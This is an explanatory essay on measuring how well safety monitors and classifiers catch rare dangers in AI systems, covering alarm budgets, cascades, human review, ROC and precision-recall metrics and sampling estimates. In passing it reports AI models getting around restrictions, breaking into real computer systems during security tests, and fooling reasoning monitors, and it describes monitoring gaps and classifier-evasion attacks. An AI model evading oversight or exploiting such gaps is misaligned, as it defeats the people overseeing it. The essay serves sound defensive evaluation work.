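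How much a false alarm disrupts an agent's work depends on what the system does next. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually tries another approach, and the system asks the user only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session. Stopping the agent at the first flag would be much more disruptive. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports that a threshold meant to flag 5% of an agent's tool calls flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. One remedy it tests is stopping the agent only when a second detector flags the same call.

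An agent's steps, like the messages in an escalating conversation, can each look acceptable alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's full sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI built it after a long-running model got around restrictions during internal use. When the company replayed a small set of those situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and it judged all the misses to be low-severity.

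### Activity that never reaches a detector

A company must first decide which of its agents' activity to monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on Anthropic's own report, describes very uneven coverage. One monitor checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. Another read only the model's output and covered all output with extended reasoning from common agent tools. A second stage removed false alarms and left about 50 records a week for researchers to read.

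If a monitor checks a random 0.2% of cases, it has at most a 0.2% chance of catching a one-off event, however good it is. Sampling works better for repeated behavior, since something that happens 350 times has about an even chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

Some gaps are accidental. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed every call by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. The monitoring also left out traffic from outside Claude Code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later reported that monitoring had expanded to most other internal use of agents.

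A later check can miss an incident if an earlier step leaves out the transcript that contains it, as happened at Anthropic. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked some transcripts that belonged in the scan, and one of them contained a fourth incident.

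Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases again is some evidence of good recall, but four cases are too few to establish it.

The company also tested its monitors on the first three incidents. Auto mode would have blocked two. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three, but they flag so much that Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests.

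Monitoring can also be turned off by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled the blocking and logging of flagged chats. Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams.

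### Human reviewers

The last stage of a cascade is often a human reviewer, who can check only a small number of cases. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab pipeline that sends tens of cases a week to human reviewers, about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. At five minutes per item, one reviewer could check about 100 a day, so the 5,000 daily false alarms in the first example would require about 50 reviewers. A team of five could read only a tenth of the flagged items. Reading the highest-scoring items first would help them catch familiar dangers, but they might never reach the rare ones, which tend to score lower.

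Reviewers also become less careful when nearly every alarm is false. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

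Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so having both check every command would have caught 943, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code wasn't at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Anthropic found that real users also approve almost everything, accepting 97% of permission requests. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

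A cascade could make human review more effective by sending people fewer requests, with a larger share of dangerous ones. Anthropic's study didn't test this, since the testers also had to approve routine requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each request for human review include a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options, and the reason the system can't decide.

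The review also has to happen while it can still change the outcome. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who used coding agents rarely watched them work and relied on checking the results afterwards. That may be enough for draft code, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

### Auditing unflagged items

None of these reviews covers items that the first stage passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged cases to help estimate how many dangers the system misses.

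However, random audits rarely find very rare dangers. In the first example, the first stage passes about 9.5 million exchanges a day, 5 of which are dangerous. A team that read 500 of the passed exchanges at random each day would find a dangerous one about once every ten years. Sending a random 1% to the second-stage model would include a dangerous one about every 20 days, and would add 95,000 checks a day, increasing that stage's workload by 19%. These automated audits can't reveal dangers that the second-stage model also fails to recognize, so people still need to read some of the sample.

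## Measuring how well rare dangers are caught

Random audits turn up very few misses, so operators learn about recall mostly by running the detector on items already known to be dangerous. The result means little unless the detector uses the same threshold as in deployment.

### Testing in the right order

In a sound test, the operator first uses recent harmless traffic to set a threshold that keeps alarms within the alarm budget. The operator then runs the detector on known positives at that threshold and counts the catches for each kind of danger. The table shows invented results, with a 95% interval for true recall based on each count.

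| Kind of danger | Tested | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 200 | 190 | 95% | 91–97% |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Toxins | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17–69% |
| All | 260 | 239 | 92% | 88–95% |

The overall figure mostly reflects performance on fraud because most of the examples were fraud. Any report that gives this figure should also give the toxin result. Only ten examples involved toxins, but they are enough to make a recall of 90% on toxins implausible.

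Picking out the kind of danger with the lowest measured detection rate biases that rate downward. If a detector truly caught 90% of each of 20 kinds of danger, and the operator tested 50 examples of each, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 82% by chance. Retesting the lowest-scoring kinds on new examples shows whether the weakness is real.

Classifiers can perform much better on some kinds of risk than on others. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety classifiers on more than 400 kinds of risk from published policies. On Instagram's rules, the classifiers' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Over four generations of Meta's Llama Guard, the average F1 score across 23 kinds of risk rose from 0.294 to 0.605, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth generations.

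### Recall at one threshold and the area under a curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The area under the curve, the AUC of earlier sections, is the chance that a random dangerous item scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is also the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but an operator who can accept a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% uses only the first thousandth of that range.

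Suppose harmless items score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Detector C raises the score of every dangerous item by 2. Detector D raises the scores of 60% of dangerous items by 6 and can't distinguish the other 40% from harmless ones.

| Measure | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 14% | 60% |
| Average recall at false-alarm rates up to 0.1% | 9% | 60% |
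| Average recall at false-alarm rates up to 10% | 59% | 62% |
| Precision-recall area, half of items dangerous | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Precision-recall area, 1 in 100,000 dangerous | 0.001 | 0.56 |

C has the larger ROC area, but D catches more than four times as many dangers at the alarm budget. C is the better choice if the operator can tolerate many more false alarms, for example in the first stage of a cascade. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, C catches 76% of dangerous items and D catches 64%.

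Partial ROC area is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen limit on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the area by that limit gives the average recall in the table's third and fourth rows. The limit has to be close to the alarm budget, because with a limit of 10% the two detectors look almost equal.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and its area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision depends on the base rate, so the area does too. In the example, C has a larger area than D on a test set that is half dangerous, but D has a much larger area than C on realistic traffic.

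The F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, also changes with the base rate. Detector B from the first example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, has an F1 of 0.95 on a test set where half the items are dangerous, and 0.018 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A useless detector that flags everything gets 0.67 on the first of these sets. Kang and colleagues built their benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. On its legal questions, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.622 and a recall of 86.6%, which imply that it also flagged about 92% of the safe questions.

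### The dispute over precision-recall area

Many developers use the area under the precision-recall curve instead of the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued that ROC plots can mislead readers about imbalanced data, because most alarms may be false even when the false-alarm rate looks tiny. They also noted that two detectors can have the same ROC area but differ greatly among their highest-scoring items.

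In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reject the conclusion that imbalance inflates ROC area. They simulated three detectors of different quality on 10,000 items, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each detector's typical ROC area stayed the same at all three base rates, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. At one point on the same ROC curve, precision was 87% when 10% of items were positive and 39% when 1% were. They recommend partial ROC area for users who care most about the highest-scoring items, as it separated two detectors that the full area couldn't.

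McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Take each dangerous item in turn and set the threshold at its score. Let f be the false-alarm rate at that threshold, g the share of all items above it, and b the base rate. Averaging over the dangerous items gives

ROC area = 1 − average of f

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (f / g)

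At high thresholds, g is small, so dividing by it gives more weight to harmless items that score above the top-scoring dangerous ones. Suppose the highest-scoring item is harmless and the next is dangerous. Swapping them raises precision at that dangerous item from 50% to 100%. If the tenth dangerous item is in position 1,001, just below a harmless one, swapping them raises precision only from 0.999% to 1%. Both swaps increase ROC area by the same amount.

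McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend precision-recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and only the highest-scoring cases matter, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend ROC area when misses are a serious problem, as in cancer screening, because users will set a low threshold and the number of cases they miss will depend on the low-scoring positives. Safety monitoring fits neither case well, because misses are a serious problem but the alarm budget keeps the threshold high, so better ranking far below the threshold prevents no misses.

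Precision-recall area can also favor groups where positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly at random, keeping the best of 15 shuffles each time. Choosing by precision-recall area worsened the ranking within the 1% group, while choosing by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew as the base rates diverged. A developer who selects a multilingual detector by its overall precision-recall area could therefore neglect the languages in which danger is rarest.

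The usual advice to prefer precision-recall area to ROC area for imbalanced data has weak support in the literature. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that precision-recall area is better for such data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that don't make the claim. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which gives guidance for medical AI, also explains that precision-recall area is lower because it measures something different, not because ROC area exaggerates performance.

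Some researchers still prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. *VAE-Inf* (2026) calls it more informative than ROC area for rare classes. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, find it useful because the score for guessing equals the share of positives, so a reader can see how far a detector beats guessing. On an image test where 90% of items are positives, for instance, guessing scores 0.90. But Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the guessing score and, separately, dividing by it, and neither made results comparable across datasets.

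The two sides disagree more about what a single number should summarize than about the mathematics. An operator who knows the alarm budget can avoid the problem by reporting recall at that budget and using Bayes' theorem to calculate precision for any base rate.

### How much a small test can show

The intervals in the first table use Wilson's formula. For an observed share p of n items,

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

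with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Catching 45 of 50 dangerous items gives an interval of about 79% to 96%, so the test can't distinguish a detector that misses one danger in five from one that misses one in 25.

A perfect test result also doesn't rule out misses. If a classifier has no misses in 300 trials, the earlier formula for the data a threshold needs gives 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n trials with no misses, the upper limit is about 3/n.

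Collecting positives by random sampling is rarely practical. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million random items contain about ten positives, though the number could easily be 4 or 17. Even if experts labelled all of them perfectly and the detector caught nine of ten positives, the confidence interval for recall would run from 60% to 98%.

The formulas assume that trials are independent, but trials in a test set often aren't. Suppose 50 attack prompts consist of ten attacks, each in five wordings, and results for wordings of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The 50 prompts then provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, according to the formula for effective votes.

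Red-teaming results need confidence intervals too. Red-teaming found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the production version of Anthropic's jailbreak defense, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. The 95% intervals are 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million attempts for the production version and 10 to 32 for the older one. They overlap widely, and chance could explain the difference, although the overlap alone doesn't show that the systems are equally good. Showing that a system has fewer than 10 vulnerabilities per million attempts would take about 300,000 attempts with no vulnerabilities found.

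The number of attempts is also a crude measure, because attackers learn from their failures and one skilled person may matter more than a thousand routine queries. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also recorded how long successful attacks took. In the older system, testers found four attacks that got it to answer all eight forbidden questions, after 27 hours on average. In the first improved version they found one, after 100 hours. One attack is too few for an average, but the hours give some indication of effort that the number of queries doesn't.

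### A benchmark with random posts

Most moderation benchmarks consist of posts that someone has already picked out. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) instead included 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, along with 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organizations. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled most of the disagreements. The researchers flagged 2.4% of the random posts, though the paper also gives this figure as 2.7%.

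They then gave several AI models the full policy and compared the results with the human labels.

| | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Recall, posts Bluesky had labelled | Recall, similar unlabelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 67% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% | 67% | 97% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31% | 58% | 98% | 86% |
| Bluesky's own service | 100% | 12% | 100% | 0% |

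All three models caught nearly all the harmful posts among those Bluesky had labelled, but only about two thirds or fewer of the harmful ones among random posts. Posts that a moderation system has already caught are probably easier to recognize, and the researchers also balanced them across nine kinds of harm. The choice of posts also determined Bluesky's own scores, which were certain to be 100% on one set and 0% on the other because the researchers had selected the posts by whether Bluesky had labelled them.

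The random sample also revealed excessive flagging in another experiment, where the models received past decisions on similar posts instead of detailed rules. Gemma 3 flagged 55.1% of random posts and Llama 4 flagged 49.2%, more than 20 times as many as people did. Flagging almost everything looked like good performance on the labelled posts because 83.7% of them were harmful.

The recall figures for random posts are imprecise because few of those posts were harmful. The figures match whole numbers of catches out of 24, which gives an interval of 47% to 82% for Gemini's 67% and 4% to 31% for Bluesky's 12%. The gap between those two is too large to be chance, but GPT-5.6's lower figure represents only two fewer catches than Gemini's. Gemini's results also imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, which is 13 times a limit of 0.1%. These harms include fairly common ones, such as nudity and rudeness,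 whereas a random sample of 1,000 posts would almost certainly contain no examples of a danger that occurs in 1 in 100,000.

### Estimating misses among unflagged items

Majumdar and colleagues judged 34.6% of the similar unlabelled posts to be harmful, so searching for posts similar to known cases found misses far faster than random sampling did. But we can't apply that percentage to the whole platform, because the similar posts don't represent unlabelled posts in general. Estimating the total requires knowing every item's chance of being selected.

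Stratified sampling divides the unflagged items into groups, usually by score, and samples some groups more heavily. If a group has N items and reviewers find m dangerous ones in a random sample of n, the estimated number of misses in that group is N × m/n. Adding the estimates for all groups gives the estimated total number of misses.

Suppose 10 million items go unflagged. Reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring ones and find 5 dangerous, which suggests about 50 misses in that group, with an interval of about 16 to 116. They also read 5,000 of the remaining 9.99 million and find none. By the 3/n rule, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.06%, or about 6,000 misses.

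If reviewers have confirmed 90 dangers among the flagged items and the detector missed only the estimated 50, recall is 64%. If it also missed another 6,000, recall is 1.5%. The sample near the threshold was well worth reading, but it can't rule out a large number of dangers that the detector scores as ordinary traffic. Lowering the upper limit on those dangers from 6,000 to 60 would take about 500,000 labels.

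Importance sampling extends the idea by giving each item its own chance of selection, π, and counting each dangerous item found as 1/π items. In the example, π is 0.1 near the threshold and about 0.0005 elsewhere, so a single dangerous item in the sample of 5,000 would add about 2,000 to the estimate.

To reduce such jumps, the operator can raise π for items that look suspicious for some other reason, such as a user report or a high score from a different kind of detector. Every item must keep some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out whatever these signals also miss.

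### Estimating rare harmful answers from a model

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one safe answer doesn't show that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small models 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer to each question by choosing the most likely token at every step, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

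Those increases are reliable only if the AI judge that decided which answers were harmful was very accurate. If it mislabeled just 1 in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, a question with only safe answers would have a 63% chance of appearing to have a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. The estimated probability of harm for each question is less sensitive to such mistakes, since the same error rate would add only 0.0001 to it.

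Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They created an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations. The pattern is the average difference between the activations for safe and unsafe examples. They then sampled k answers from the unsafe version and calculated

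estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Steering too strongly makes the estimate unstable. The unsafe version may rarely give the kinds of harmful answers the original model would give, so most samples miss them and the occasional sample that contains one gets an enormous weight. Angell and colleagues kept the two models close by mixing their probabilities at each token and returning to the original model after the first part of an answer. They chose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

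The method generally matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It could also estimate how often a model and its detector fail together, by counting only harmful answers that the detector doesn't flag.

Small changes in a question's wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully. When another model rephrased the question, that chance rose to 19% for the worst of 25 versions. A test with one wording per question can therefore miss most of the risk.

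Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new questions. If a share F of questions have a probability of harm no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. Estimates from 30% of the rephrased questions gave accurate predictions for the other 70%. But they split the questions at random, so nearly every original question had versions in both parts. Predicting the risk from a new kind of question would be harder. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and they haven't yet tested it on reasoning models or long conversations.

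### When the test data mislead

Synthetic positives can fill gaps where real cases are scarce. Kang and colleagues built their benchmark by having language models with few safeguards write examples that broke each rule, then paired each one with a harmless example written on the same topic. This covers rules that no one has yet broken in public. But a detector may respond to the writing style of the model that produced the examples, and the examples include only dangers that someone thought to describe. Evaluations should report results on synthetic and real positives separately, even if there are only a few real ones.

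Attackers also alter inputs to evade detectors. Kang and colleagues took dangerous examples that five leading classifiers had all flagged and added text designed to evade detection. The altered examples got past WildGuard 19.8% of the time and Granite Guardian 5B 92.8% of the time, although Granite Guardian had done about as well as WildGuard or better on many of the unaltered examples.

A detector's recall can fall even if nobody attacks the detector. Richardson and colleagues' finding that ROC curves don't depend on the base rate holds only while the mix of dangerous items stays the same. The earlier detector, which catches 90 of 95 fraud requests and no toxin requests, would drop from 90% recall to 47% if toxin requests grew to half of all dangerous items. Operators will notice a change in harmless traffic from the number of alarms, but they have to keep collecting and testing new positives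 to notice a change in the dangerous items.

Label errors matter most near the threshold. If 50 of 100,000 supposedly harmless items are really dangerous and the detector scores them highly, they will take up half of a 100-alarm limit. The operator will then set the threshold too high and underestimate recall. Mislabelled positives also lower measured recall. If 5 of 100 supposed positives are harmless, even a perfect detector will appear to miss 5%. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than the 24 they finally judged harmful.

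In a fair review, reviewers recheck both the detector's apparent errors and a sample of its apparent successes, without knowing which are which. Rechecking only the apparent errors could raise the detector's score but not lower it.

Choosing a threshold on the test set makes results look too good. In its credit card test, *VAE-Inf* flags the top 0.17% of items because 0.17% of them are fraudulent. This treats every method equally, but an operator doesn't know the true share in advance. It also forces precision, recall and F1 to be equal, because the number of flagged items matches the number of frauds, so each false alarm means one missed fraud.

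Trying many settings and reporting the best result also inflates measured recall. If 20 versions of a detector all have a true recall of 90% and their errors are independent, the best measured recall on 50 positives will usually be 96% or 98%. A developer should choose the version and threshold on one set of data and measure recall on another.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a detector for rare dangers should state:

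- what counts as one item, what counts as dangerous, and who labelled the data
- the source, dates and number of the harmless items that set the threshold, and the false-alarm rate on separate harmless items
- recall at that threshold, with the number of positives and a 95% interval
- the same figures for each kind of danger, language and input length, including kinds with too few examples to judge
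- separate results for real, synthetic and adversarial positives
- the expected precision and number of alarms per day at several plausible base rates
- how many models, settings and thresholds the developer tried, and which data decided among them
- how many unflagged items people checked, how they chose them, and the largest number of misses that the results still allow
- how the test counted refusals, unusable outputs and items that never reached the detector
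- when the operator last repeated the test on new traffic and new attacks
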